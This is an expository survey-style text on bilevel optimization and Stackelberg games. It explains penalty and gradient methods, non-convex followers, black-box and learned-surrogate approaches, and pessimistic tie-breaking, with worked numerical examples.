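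*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a penalty method that needs neither restriction. The follower's objective and constraints must be convex in y, its feasible region must be bounded, and Slater's condition must hold with the same slack G for every x. The follower's multipliers then never exceed 2LD/G, where L bounds the slope of its objective and D bounds the size of its feasible region, so it is safe to cap them.

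The method penalises the duality gap, which is the difference between the follower's cost and the lower bound on that cost given by the multipliers. The leader's objective includes this gap times 1/ε as a penalty term, and the method searches over x, y and the multipliers together. In the duopoly with a capacity of 3.2, the gap at x = 4.4 and y = 3.2 is 0 if the multiplier is 1.2 and 0.36 if it is 0.

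With exact gradients, the new method takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations, ignoring logarithms. Earlier methods by Lu and Mei needed ε⁻⁷, or ε⁻⁶ when the follower's problem is strongly convex, because they used a second penalty weight for the follower's constraints. Their methods still work when Slater's condition fails, but the new one may not. With noisy gradients, the new method needs ε⁻⁹.

The result is an approximate KKT point of the single-level problem, where the follower's cost is within about ε of its optimum. This is weaker than a stationary point of φ, and φ may have no gradient there. Without strong convexity, a small error in the follower's cost can also mean a large error in the leader's cost, as in earlier examples.

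Shen and colleagues tested the method on generated linear games with up to 300 variables per player and 15 follower constraints. With tuned step sizes, it reached a leader's objective of −462.92 on the largest games, compared with −461.45 and −448.36 for the two methods by Lu and Mei (lower is better). With the step sizes from the theory, it reached only −438.58, and the better of the two older methods reached −455.91.

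## What can gradient methods do when the follower has many optima or flat regions?

If the follower's objective rises fast enough away from its optima, gradient methods can still find a stationary point of φ, the leader's objective after the follower responds. If the follower has several local optima of different quality, these methods usually track one of them as the leader's decision x changes, so the leader's actual cost can be much higher than the computed cost.

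### A chain that gradient steps cross too slowly

The methods in the previous section need the follower's curvature to stay above a fixed positive number. Chen and colleagues construct a game that shows what can happen without such a bound. The follower has q variables, all starting at 0, and minimises

f = ⅛[(y₁ − 1/√q)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + … + (y_q − y_{q−1})²].

The only best response is to set every variable to 1/√q. At the start, the slope is non-zero only in y₁, so the first gradient step changes only y₁. The second step can change y₂, the third y₃, and so on.

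The leader's cost is 2(x + 1)² times a sum over only the second half of the follower's variables, where each small variable y contributes y²/2. At the true response the sum is 1/4, so φ(x) = (x + 1)²/2 and the leader should choose x = −1. But as long as the second half of the variables is zero, the leader's cost appears to be zero for every x. Its gradient is also zero, so x never leaves its starting point, 0.

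A method that takes T leader steps, with K follower steps each, fails in this way when q = 2TK. For example, with 10 leader steps and 50 follower steps each, the chain has 1,000 variables and the method reaches at most the first 500. The theorem covers every method that changes a variable only after some computed gradient was non-zero in that variable. This includes standard versions of implicit differentiation, unrolling and penalty methods.

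The chain grows with the number of steps, so each game is hard for these methods only for a limited number of steps. For any fixed q the follower's objective is strongly convex, but with 1,000 variables its condition number κ is about 1.6 million. Solving the follower's linear equations directly would give the response at once. The theorem rules out a guarantee for gradient methods that assumes only convexity and smoothness and holds for any curvature and number of variables.

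Gradient methods can still achieve a weaker goal. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which x does not affect the follower's objective f, which may be non-convex. It seeks a point where the follower's gradient is small and no nearby point lowers F noticeably without raising f. Its method can bring both the gradient and the possible decrease in F below ε in about ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations. In the chain with 1,000 variables, the starting point already nearly passes this test. The follower's objective there is only 0.000125 above its optimum, although y is at distance 1 from the best response and φ has a slope of 1.

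### Many optima of equal value

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition excludes long chains without requiring convexity. For some fixed μ > 0, the follower's gradient must satisfy

‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x, y) − v(x)) at every y.

The slope can then be zero only at a global optimum, and a response whose objective value is nearly optimal must be close to a best response. For example, y² + 3 sin² y curves downwards around y = π/2, but it satisfies the condition because its squared slope is always at least 0.35 times its value. The function ½(y₁ + y₂ − x)², which has a whole line of optima, also satisfies it. The earlier example with two valleys violates the condition, because at x = 0.5 the slope is zero at the bottom of the left valley, where the follower's objective is about 1 above its optimum.

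The PL condition alone does not make φ smooth. In an example by Chen and colleagues, F = x·y₁ and f = ½y₂², with y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 1. The follower is indifferent to y₁, so φ(x) is min(x, 0) in the optimistic version and max(x, 0) in the pessimistic version, and both have a kink at x = 0. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) cites a proof that, under the PL condition, kinks always bend downwards in the optimistic version and upwards in the pessimistic version. No local minimum of φ can lie at a downward kink, so the optimistic version is easier for a descent method.

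To remove the kinks, Kwon and co-authors assumed that the penalised objective f + F/λ also satisfies the condition, with the same μ for every large λ. This assumption is strong because it implies that F is constant over the set of best responses. If the follower minimises ½(y₁ + y₂ − x)², the assumption holds when the leader's objective is (y₁ + y₂ − 2)² but fails when it is (y₁ − 1)².

Neural networks are a common motivation for the PL condition, because many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. The stronger assumption can still hold if these settings make the same predictions, but not if they give different errors on the leader's validation data.

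Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that the penalty method from the previous section finds a point where the slope of φ is below ε in about ε⁻² evaluations with exact gradients. It needs about ε⁻⁴ if only the leader's gradients are noisy and ε⁻⁶ if both players' are. (For the ε⁻⁴ bound, the paper's theorem puts the noise in the leader's gradients, but its introduction puts it in the follower's.) These are the same powers of ε as for a strongly convex follower, and Kwon and co-authors had needed one more factor of 1/ε in each case. The bounds also grow like κ⁴, κ⁶ and κ¹² respectively, so for κ = 10 the last factor is a trillion. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (2025), an earlier method called BOME needs about ε⁻³ evaluations to reach an approximate KKT point and requires a constraint qualification.

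### One optimum in a flat spot

*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers problems where the follower's optimum is unique but the curvature there can be zero. A function is uniformly convex with exponent p if, for some μ > 0, its value at a distance d from any point is at least (μ/p)dᵖ above its tangent at that point. Strong convexity is the case p = 2.

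In their example the follower minimises y⁴/4 − y sin x, for which p = 4. Its response is y = (sin x)^(1/3), which has infinite slope at x = 0. But the leader's cost is y³, so φ(x) = sin x, which is smooth. If the leader's cost were y, φ would have infinite slope at 0.

The theory therefore assumes that F is a smooth function of yᵖ⁻¹ (here y³) and that any flat spot is at the same known y for every x. The usual hypergradient formula then works with derivatives taken with respect to yᵖ⁻¹ instead of y.

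With noisy gradients and Hessian products, the method of Wu and colleagues needs about ε^(6−5p) evaluations. That is ε⁻⁴ for p = 2, which is optimal, but ε⁻¹⁴ for p = 4. It is not known whether the bound is optimal for larger p, and the user has to know p in advance. The method also beat existing ones in a test on text data with 10% of the labels wrong, but the theory does not explain that result because the follower's problem, training a recurrent neural network, is not convex.

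### Valleys that keep their shape

A different kind of condition is needed when the follower's objective has local minima with different values. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*, require the follower's Hessian to be invertible at every stationary point, for every x. If the follower has only one variable, this means the curvature is never zero where the slope is zero.

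In the two-valley example, where the follower minimises (y² − 1)² − xy, the condition fails only at x ≈ ±1.54. Between those values, both valleys and the hill separating them move smoothly with x. At x ≈ 1.54 the left valley merges with the hill and disappears. Bolte and colleagues prove that a typical polynomial follower satisfies the condition for almost every x. But at the exceptions a valley can vanish, and a method following it has to jump to another.

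*Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (Arbel and Mairal, 2022) also allows flat valleys, as long as they keep their shape as x changes. If the follower minimises (y₁² + y₂² − 1 − x)², its optima form a circle whose radius changes smoothly with x, which is allowed. If it minimises (y₁² + y₂² − 1)² − xy₁, the optima form a full circle at x = 0, but any small change in x leaves only one optimum. The point where the follower's descent ends can then jump to the other side of the circle.

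These conditions make local responses change smoothly but do not make them globally optimal.

### Following one valley

When the follower has many optima or flat regions, gradient methods usually take some follower steps from the previous y, then one leader step, and repeat. Bolte and colleagues prove that this approximately solves a relaxed problem in which the follower may choose any of its local minima. In the two-valley example, where the leader minimises (x − 0.5)² + (y + 1)², the result depends on which valley y starts in.

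| Point | x | y | Leader's cost at this point | Leader's cost after the follower's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached from the left valley | 0.49 | −0.93 | 0.005 | 4.23 |
| Reached from the right valley | 0.27 | 1.03 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| Optimistic equilibrium | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the method starts in the left valley, x increases past 0. The right valley is then deeper and the follower's best response is at y ≈ 1.06, but the method cannot detect this from the gradients. When it starts in the right valley, it reports the true cost, but that cost is far above the optimum.

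Running the method from both valleys and comparing the results would not find the equilibrium either, because the equilibrium lies at the jump in φ and is not a stationary point of the relaxed problem. Finding it requires comparing the depths of the valleys.

Arbel and Mairal describe the result of such methods as the equilibrium of a different game. In this game, a selection map takes the current x and y and returns a stationary point of the follower's problem, which must be y itself if y is already stationary. One such map returns the point where gradient descent with very small steps would end if started from y. At x = 0.5 it sends y = −1 to −0.93 and y = 0.5 to 1.06. The leader minimises its cost at the selected point, and in equilibrium neither player can improve to first order. They prove that unrolling finds such equilibria up to an error from stopping the descent early, and that a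 correction based on implicit differentiation removes this error.

Some methods also let the leader choose the follower's starting point, as when researchers look for initial weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Bolte and colleagues prove that if the follower then takes a fixed number of small steps, the stationary points are the same as if the leader chose both x and y. In the two-valley example at x = 0.5, a follower that starts at y ≈ −1.13 and takes two steps of size 0.05 lands on y = −1, the leader's ideal response, although this is not a local minimum for the follower. The problem may be milder in practice, because they also prove that such methods tend to stay near good local solutions for many iterations.

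### Hilltops and saddle points

A follower method that only looks for a zero slope can also stop at a local maximum or a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the follower minimises y⁴/4 − xy²/2 and the leader minimises (x − 2)² + y². The leader's objective is 0 at x = 2, y = 0, but y = 0 is a local maximum for the follower. The follower's true responses to x = 2 are y = ±√2, which give the leader a value of 2. For positive x the follower chooses y² = x, so the leader's objective becomes φ(x) = (x − 2)² + x, which has its minimum of 1.75 at x = 1.5.

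Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the follower's curvature to be non-negative in every direction. When the follower's slope is close to zero, their method, PROBE, moves y by a small random amount and continues the descent. If the follower's cost then falls by enough, the point was not a minimum. Otherwise, PROBE accepts the point, adds a small quadratic term to the follower's objective to make the Hessian invertible, and computes a hypergradient. The quadratic term shrinks over time.

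The proved rate implies that bringing this hypergradient below ε takes about ε⁻⁵ leader steps. Since the number of follower steps per leader step also grows, the total is about ε⁻¹³ follower steps. The method reached a lower validation loss than four earlier methods when choosing a mix of training data for a language model with 3 billion parameters. But it is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, and only if every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a direction in which the objective curves downwards. Both valleys in the two-valley example satisfy this guarantee.

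### Local Stackelberg equilibria

A local Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which y is a local minimum for the follower and x is a local minimum of the leader's cost when the follower's response moves smoothly from y as x changes. With one variable per player, a point qualifies if the follower's slope and the leader's total slope are zero and both curvatures are positive. In the two-valley example, the first two points in the table qualify but the optimistic equilibrium does not, so a global equilibrium need not be a local one.

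Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026) find such points with sliding-mode control, a technique from control engineering. Their algorithm pushes the follower's slope and the leader's total slope towards zero at the same time. It uses the derivatives of both slopes to cancel the effect of each player's step on the other.

The algorithm was run from 500 random starting points and compared with eight other methods. A run succeeded if the square root of the sum of the two squared slopes was below 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 iterations. The algorithm succeeded in every run and reached this threshold after a median of 26 iterations. Two other methods also succeeded in every run but took a median of 456 iterations. Three succeeded in 42% to 53% of runs, and the other three never succeeded.

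In this experiment the follower minimised (y − h(x))² + 0.1y⁴, with h(x) = 0.8x − 0.2x³. This objective is strongly convex in y, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The success criterion did not test whether y was the follower's best response, and here it did not need to. The experiment therefore does not show how the algorithm behaves when the follower's problem is non-convex.

The comparison of speeds also depends on the step size, which was 0.0135 for all methods. If the curvature is 2, a gradient step of this size reduces the slope by only 2.7%, so it takes about 450 iterations to bring it from 2.6 to 10⁻⁵. With a step ten times larger, it would take about 40, if the method remained stable. The new algorithm also inverts a matrix with one row for every variable of both players, and it generally uses third derivatives of the follower's objective. This takes little computation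 here, where each player has one variable, but a lot when the follower has a million.

### When a local answer is the right model

One defence of these methods is that real followers also settle in local optima. Arbel and Mairal make this argument for tuning training settings, where the follower is a training algorithm that cannot find the global optimum of a neural network's loss. They add that the optimistic and pessimistic versions are both unrealistic there, because the follower should not have access to the validation data that determine the leader's objective.

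The argument is convincing when the leader will use the y it computed. If someone tunes the settings and then deploys the trained weights, the leader's actual cost is the validation error of those weights, even if better weights exist. The argument is weaker if they keep only the settings and train a new model from another starting point, because training may then end in a different local minimum.

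When the follower is a separate decision maker, such as a competitor or an attacker, y is only a prediction of what it will do. The local answer is then right only if the follower starts in the predicted valley and adjusts in small steps. At x = 0.49 in the two-valley example, a follower in the left valley would have to accept a cost increase of about 0.56 to cross the hill, after which its cost would be about 0.98 lower than at the start. A customer with fixed habits might stay in the left valley, but a firm that compares all its options would switch.

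If the follower's problem is too large for the global check described earlier, the leader can run a local method on it from many starting points with x fixed. If any run finds a lower follower cost, the computed response is not the best one. In the example, a single run from y = 1 is enough to show this. If no run does, a better response may still exist, since a limited number of starting points may miss it when there are many variables.

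## What can be done when the follower's problem has no usable structure?

The leader can still search by trial and error. It picks a decision x, finds the follower's response by running a simulation or a search, records its own cost, and uses the results to pick the next x. This works without formulas or gradients, but it can take millions of evaluations and gives no proof that the final decision is optimal.

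*Information-Theoretic Bayesian Optimization for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Kanayama, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from materials design. A designer wants a crystal with a certain physical property, but the atoms settle into whatever arrangement has the lowest energy. If the property F and the energy f both come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, the designer can compute their values at a chosen pair (x, y) but learns nothing else about either function. Researchers call such a function a black box and judge a method by how many evaluations it needs.

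### Nested search

The simplest method is nested search. An outer search tries different leader decisions, and an inner search looks for the follower's response to each. If the outer search tries 1,000 decisions and each inner search needs 1,000 evaluations, the total is a million evaluations. That takes about 12 days at one second per evaluation, and almost two years at one minute.

Sinha, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Bilevel Optimization based on Iterative Approximation of Multiple Mappings*, measured how much computation this takes on the SMD problems, a set of test games with known solutions and adjustable difficulties. They searched over the leader's decisions with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate decisions, combines and slightly changes the better ones, and drops the weaker ones. On the first SMD problem, with five variables per player, the search took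 760 leader evaluations and about 1.8 million follower evaluations, or more than 2,300 for each leader evaluation. The runs stopped when both players' objective values were within 0.01 of the known optimum, a test that can't be used on a real problem, where the optimum is unknown.

### Learning the response from earlier solves

Similar leader decisions usually lead to similar responses, so much of the work of solving the follower's problem for each decision is repetitive. In Stackelberg's duopoly, solving it at x = 0, 6 and 12 gives y = 6, 3 and 0. A quadratic fitted to these points gives the exact response, y = (12 − x)/2, so the leader could evaluate any other x without solving the follower's problem again.

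BLEAQ-II, the method of Sinha and colleagues, fits such functions locally:

1. Draw 50 random leader decisions, solve the follower's problem for each, and store the results in an archive.
2. Choose good members of the population as parents and combine them into two new leader decisions.
3. For each new x, take nearby entries from the archive and fit two quadratics, one to the response y and one to the follower's optimal value v(x).
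4. Use whichever fits better. The first gives y directly. With the second, look for the y that is best for the leader among those with an estimated follower cost of at most v(x).
5. Every few rounds, use the fitted functions to look for a better x near the best one so far. Solve the follower's problem properly there, and keep the new x if it is an improvement.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the population has almost stopped varying.

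An earlier version, in *Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Single-Objective Bilevel Optimization* (2013), fitted only the follower's response. On the first five SMD problems with ten variables in total, BLEAQ-II needed 36,000 to 68,000 follower evaluations, while nested search needed 1.0 to 1.8 million. BLEAQ-II also solved two problems that nested search could not. The last six problems have tight constraints and many local optima. BLEAQ-II solved all six with five variables, but every method failed on them with ten.

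Fitting the response fails when the follower has several best responses. Sinha and colleagues added two follower variables, p and q, to eight small test games, with (p − q)² in the follower's objective and p² + q² in the leader's. The follower is then indifferent between all responses with p = q, but the leader wants both to be zero. Fitting the response and nested search both failed on all eight games. Fitting v(x) still worked in most runs, with a median of 2,500 to 6,300 follower evaluations, because v(x) has a single value for each x, however many best responses the follower has.

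Neither fit works well when the follower's response jumps. In the two-valley example, the follower's responses to x = ±0.5 and ±1 are about ±1.06 and ±1.11. The best quadratic fit to these points predicts y = 0.13 at x = 0.1, which is near the top of the hill, while the true response is 1.01. A quadratic fitted to v at the same points gives −0.33 at x = 0, where v is 0, so no response there would satisfy the constraint f(x, y) ≤ v(x) if the fit replaced v.

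### Stopping the follower's search early

Ong and Akimoto (2026), in *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation*, shorten the follower's search instead. They use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates' costs. If three leader decisions appear to cost 5.1, 3.2 and 4.0 after one round of follower search, and 4.6, 2.7 and 3.9 after the next, their ranking has not changed, so the method stops the follower search even though the responses are still inexact. It also stores the results of earlier follower searches and starts each new one from the stored result that gives the follower the lowest cost at the new x.

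The method was tested on 19 games with 20 variables per player, a limit of 10 million evaluations and a target error of 0.000001. On the first SMD problem, it needed a median of 188,000 follower evaluations, compared with 2.5 million for BL-CMA-ES, a fully nested method. It solved 15 of the 19 games in at least three quarters of its runs, while BL-CMA-ES did so for 11.

Some of its failures come from the same shortcuts. In one game, the follower has infinitely many best responses, and the method cannot select the one the leader prefers because its outer search covers only x. BL-CMA-ES, which searches over x and y together, solved this game. In another game, the ranking settled before the responses were accurate, so early stopping left a median error of 39. The method solved that game with early stopping switched off.

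### When each evaluation takes hours

Bayesian optimisation is designed for functions so slow to evaluate that only tens or hundreds of evaluations are possible. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function's value at every untried point with a margin of error, and then evaluates the point that looks most useful. Fitting the model to n evaluations means inverting a matrix with n rows, which takes almost no time compared with an hour-long simulation but makes the method unsuitable for millions of fast evaluations.

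Early versions used Bayesian optimisation only for the leader. The first, according to *Exploiting Separability in Multi-Scale Grey-Box Bayesian Optimization* (2026), used a gradient-based solver for the follower's problem at every x. Chew, Nguyen and Low (2025), in *BILBO*, search both levels at once, with a separate model for F, for f and for each constraint. Each step has three parts:

- Set aside every pair (x, y) where y is almost certainly not the follower's best response. For example, if the follower's cost is probably between 2 and 4 for one response and between 5 and 7 for another, the second cannot be optimal.
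- Among the remaining pairs, pick the one that could be best for the leader, given the margins of error.
- Evaluate only one function, the one with the largest estimated error at that pair.

Chew and colleagues prove that, if both players have finitely many options, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero with high probability for commonly used models. The regret at a step is the largest of the leader's shortfall, the follower's shortfall and any constraint violation. But the formula measures the leader's shortfall at the y that the method evaluated, not at the follower's true response. In the earlier variant of Schmidt's example, the response that understates the leader's cost by about 1 has a regret of only 0.001. Chew and colleagues mention this danger, citing the game of Beck and colleagues.

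Kanayama and colleagues choose the pair they expect to give the most information about the equilibrium and both players' values there. They assume that the follower always has a unique best response. They note that methods like BILBO depend on a parameter that balances exploring new points against exploiting good ones, and that the value theory recommends often does not perform best.

### Training a network on solved games

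Sometimes the follower's problem has a formula but is a hard discrete search, and there are many similar games to solve. Dumouchelle, Julien and colleagues (2024) train a neural network for such cases in *Neur2BiLO*. One of their test games is knapsack interdiction, in which the leader removes some items and the follower packs the most valuable selection of the rest that fits. In the earlier example, the bag holds 5 kg, and the items weigh 2, 3 and 4 kg and are worth 4, 4 and 6. The follower gets 8 if the leader removes the 4 kg item and 6 if the leader removes either of the others.

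The method has four steps:

1. Generate 1,000 games, draw 100 leader decisions for each, and solve the follower's problem for all 100,000 combinations.
2. Train a network to predict φ(x), the leader's objective after the follower responds, or v(x), from the game's data and x.
3. Write the network as a mixed-integer program. Each unit in it outputs the larger of zero and a linear expression, which takes a few linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable. A standard solver then finds the x with the best predicted φ(x), or solves the optimal-value reformulation with the prediction in place of v(x).
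4. Keep x and solve the follower's problem exactly, to get the true response and the true cost.

In the version with v(x), the network may predict that the follower can still get 6.5 without the first item. No packing would then satisfy the constraint, so the method allows a shortfall and penalises it.

For the knapsack games, step 1 took less than three minutes on 30 processors, and training took 30 to 80 minutes. The table gives the average gap to the best known value and the average solving time for a network that predicts φ(x).

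| Game | Network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack interdiction, 18 to 30 items | 1.9% in 0.9 seconds | Exact solver: 0% in 95 seconds |
| Knapsack interdiction, 100 items | 0.7% in 27 seconds | Exact solver: 7.6% after one hour |
| Protecting a computer network, 10 to 500 nodes | 1.1% in 0.4 seconds | Exact solver: 1.5%, with a limit of one hour |
| Choosing which roads to build | 1.8% in 0.01 seconds | KKT method: 1.8% after 10 seconds, 0.3% after 30 seconds |

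A rule without any learning did even better on the 100-item games. It assumes that the follower packs items in order of value per kilogram, and its average gap was 0.05% on those games but 7.2% on the smaller ones. There is also an exact algorithm for knapsack interdiction with a single weight limit, so the slow general solver is not the only alternative there.

If every prediction of φ(x) is within α of the true value, the chosen decision is at most 2α worse for the leader than the best one. But the measured errors are averages over random decisions, while the solver looks for the x with the lowest prediction, which may be one where the prediction is far too low. Dumouchelle and colleagues report mean errors below 0.00001 for the knapsack networks, on values that average between 2 and 13. Yet in one group of 22-item games, the chosen decisions were on average 14% worse than the optimum.

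Elrefaei, Hua and colleagues (2026) also found in *Graph4BiLO* that better predictions need not lead to better decisions. The most accurate of their small test networks let the follower keep an average value of 0.600, while a less accurate one let the follower keep only 0.540. Their main aim was to train one network for games of every size. On 100-item games, its decisions were nearly as good as Neur2BiLO's, with an average value of 2.66 against 2.62 for Neur2BiLO, but it used the whole hour allowed, while Neur2BiLO took 0.15 seconds. Writing the larger network as constraints adds as many as 28,896 yes-or-no variables. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on 20-item games reached an average value of 1.61 on 60-item games, compared with 3.49 for an exact solver after an hour.

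*Learning to Solve Bilevel Programs with Binary Tender* (2024), by Zhou, Jiang and Shen, also fits networks to v(x), but trains them for one game at a time. On knapsack games, Dumouchelle and colleagues' method was about 1,000 times faster than this one, and its errors were 10 to 100 times smaller.

An approximation of v(x) gives a lower bound on the leader's optimal cost if it never falls below v(x). The cuts that Mitsos and colleagues build from known responses meet this condition. *Network Relaxations for Discrete Bilevel Optimization under Linear Interactions* (2024) constructs approximations that also meet it for discrete followers, using networks of nodes and arrows, not neural networks. A trained neural network can overestimate or underestimate v(x), so it gives no bound.

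### Mistakes that look like good decisions

Without a lower bound, the user of a method on a real problem cannot tell whether the search has found the optimum or is stuck. On one SMD test problem where the follower has many local optima, the method of Ong and Akimoto found the leader's optimal value in at least half of its runs, but about a quarter of the runs ended with an error above 1.

Inexact follower solves also bias the outer search towards decisions where the error helps the leader. In the two-valley example at x = 0.5, a response in the wrong valley makes the leader's cost look like 0.005 instead of 4.23. Suppose the inner search finds the right valley 95% of the time. If the outer search tries 100 decisions close to 0.5, the chance that at least one inner search ends in the wrong valley is 99.4%. The decision with the wrong response then has the lowest recorded cost, so the outer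 search returns it. Trying more leader decisions makes this more likely.

Checking only the final decision, as described earlier, would reveal the mistake but not repair the search. It is better to repeat the follower's search from new starting points whenever a decision is about to become the best so far. In this example, if the repeats are independent, the chance that the original search and five repeats all miss the right valley is about 1 in 60 million.

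### When these methods are the sensible choice

If the follower's problem has a formula and the game is small, an exact solver is better, as in the knapsack games with up to 30 items. For larger or less regular games, Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, observe that people usually simplify the game to a single-level problem and accept a satisfactory answer. But the leader then optimises against a follower who may not behave like the real one. Searching the real game, then solving the follower's problem accurately for the chosen decision, at least shows how well that decision will do for the leader.

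The choice between the search methods depends mainly on how long each evaluation takes. Evolutionary search suits simulations that take a fraction of a second, and Bayesian optimisation suits those that take hours. Training a network is worthwhile only if the leader will face many similar games, because it starts with 100,000 follower solves, the same number as 100 nested searches that each try 1,000 leader decisions.

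## What if the follower does not break ties in the leader's favour?

The leader can then lose far more than in the optimistic calculation. In the example with two valleys, the optimistic optimum is x = 0 with a loss of 0.25, but if the follower picks the other valley at x = 0, the leader's loss is 4.25. A cautious leader can plan for the worst tie-break, or for a follower that does not optimise exactly. A small change in x is often enough to protect the leader, but the cautious problem may have no best decision and is harder to compute.

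### Why most methods assume a cooperative follower

The optimistic version is convenient because the leader can minimise over x and y together, and because a solution is easier to guarantee. Salas proves that one exists if F and f are continuous, the leader's decisions form a closed and bounded set, and the follower's options form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously with x.

For a single follower the assumption can be reasonable. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that an indifferent follower loses nothing by doing the leader a favour. An attacker or a competitor has no reason to do so, though, and the leader's best decision may then change. In an example from Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019), in *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, the follower is always indifferent between Q and R, and the leader's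 costs are:

| Leader plays | Follower picks Q | Follower picks R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

An optimistic leader plays B and expects a cost of 1. A pessimistic leader plays T, which costs at most 3.

A leader with some idea of how the follower breaks ties can weight the responses by probability instead. In another of their examples, the leader chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise x + y, and the follower is indifferent between y = x² and y = −x². The optimistic decision is x = −1, which gives a value of −2, and the pessimistic one is x = −1/2, which gives −1/4. If the leader puts the probability of the bad response, x², at 75% or less, x = −1 minimises the expected value of x + y.

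### When no best decision exists

The pessimistic version of the example with two valleys has no solution, because any slightly negative x can be improved by moving it closer to zero. In other games, whether a best decision exists can depend on the leader's range. In a game from *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, by Oliver Stein and Alain Zemkoho, the leader minimises x + y and the follower minimises xy, with y between 0 and 1. The leader's worst-case value is x + 1 when x is zero or negative, and x when x is positive. If x can be anything from −2 to 1, the best decision is x = −2, with a value of −1. If the range starts at −0.5 instead, no best decision exists. The value is 0.5 at x = −0.5 and approaches 0 as positive x shrinks towards zero, but it is 1 at x = 0.

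A solution exists if the leader's decisions form a closed and bounded set and φ is lower semicontinuous, which rules out jumps like these. Pujara and Sinha give another sufficient condition, which requires smooth functions, a bounded feasible region, and that every best response at x be the limit of best responses at nearby decisions, from whichever side they approach x. The example with two valleys fails this condition because y = 1 is a best response at x = 0, but the best responses to negative x stay near −1.

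The condition holds if the follower has a single best response that varies continuously with x. Salas proves that it also holds if the feasible region is bounded, the follower's objective is linear and does not depend on x, and x only shifts the follower's linear constraints. Bounded linear bilevel programs without coupling constraints therefore always have a pessimistic solution.

### The third level

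The pessimistic leader minimises over x the maximum of F over all y that minimise f. The leader cannot simply choose y, because the minimum over x and the maximum over y do not merge into a single minimisation. To confirm the value of F for a proposed decision, the leader must also check that no other best response gives a higher value. For linear games the problem stays in NP despite this check, but general methods need some way to remove a level of optimisation.

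One way is to let the leader propose a response z and then assume the worst y that is at least as good for the follower as z:

minimise over x and z the maximum of F(x, y) over all feasible y with f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z).

The better the proposed response z is for the follower, the fewer responses y the leader has to guard against. The leader therefore gains by proposing a best response, and the follower's minimisation drops out of the problem. This leaves a min-max problem in which the leader's decisions restrict the inner player's options. Such problems are hard to solve even when the two players are direct opponents.

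### Guarding against nearly optimal responses

Another approach, which can restore a solution, allows the follower any response whose objective value is within ε of its optimum. In Schmidt's game, the leader minimises x² + y and the follower minimises −xy, with y between 0 and 1. If x is below −ε, the follower may choose any y up to ε/|x|, so the leader's worst value is x² + ε/|x|. For ε = 0.01, this is lowest at x ≈ −0.17, where it is about 0.088. If the follower optimises exactly at this x, the leader's value is 0.029. As ε shrinks, the leader's best x moves towards 0 and the worst value approaches 0, which the leader never reaches in the original game.

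Salas proves that a solution exists for any fixed ε above zero if the follower's objective is strictly convex and its set of options is convex and changes continuously with x. Convexity is enough, because moving a tolerated response slightly towards the optimum brings it strictly inside the tolerance, and it stays inside when x changes a little.

For a non-convex follower, it matters whether the leader guards against responses that are exactly ε worse for the follower than its best one. In the two-valley example with ε = 0.01, the follower may choose the right valley as long as x is at least about −0.005. This only moves the jump from 0 to −0.005, and the leader still has no best decision. If the leader guards only against responses that are worse for the follower by strictly less than ε, the right valley is excluded at x ≈ −0.005 itself, and that point becomes the solution.

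Wiesemann and co-authors use this version in a 2013 method for followers whose options do not depend on x. The method minimises an upper limit t on the leader's objective F. For every response y, it requires either that the follower's objective is at least ε higher at y than at z, or that F(x, y) ≤ t. For y = 1 and z = −1, the first condition is x ≤ −0.005 and the second is t ≥ (x − 0.5)² + 4. The method starts with a few responses and adds others as needed, much like the cuts in the optimistic case. It needs a global solver for each non-convex subproblem.

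### Giving the follower a single response

A leader can also change the follower's objective slightly so that ties disappear. Caruso and colleagues describe two such changes. Tikhonov regularisation adds a small multiple of y² to the follower's cost function, which favours small responses. Proximal regularisation adds a small multiple of the squared distance from the previous response, which penalises moving away from it.

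Adding a term that penalises large responses can lead to a different decision from adding one that penalises moving away from the previous response. If the follower in Schmidt's game minimises −xy + (μ/2)y², it responds to x = 0 with y = 0, and the leader chooses x = 0, the optimistic solution. Suppose instead that the previous response was y = 1 and the added term is 0.05(y − 1)². The follower then stays at 1 when x = 0 and moves all the way to 0 only when x is −0.1 or lower. The leader chooses x = −0.1, with a cost of 0.01.

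Neither change gives the pessimistic version in general, because neither accounts for what hurts the leader. Either is a good model if the follower actually prefers small responses or dislikes moving.

### Turning the worst case into an optimistic problem

Molodtsov's method has the follower minimise f − θF instead of f, for a small θ, so that it breaks ties against the leader. The leader then solves an optimistic game with this new follower. In the example with two valleys and θ = 0.005, the follower prefers the right valley whenever x is above about −0.01. At x ≈ −0.01 it is indifferent, so the optimistic leader can choose that point, where F is about 0.26.

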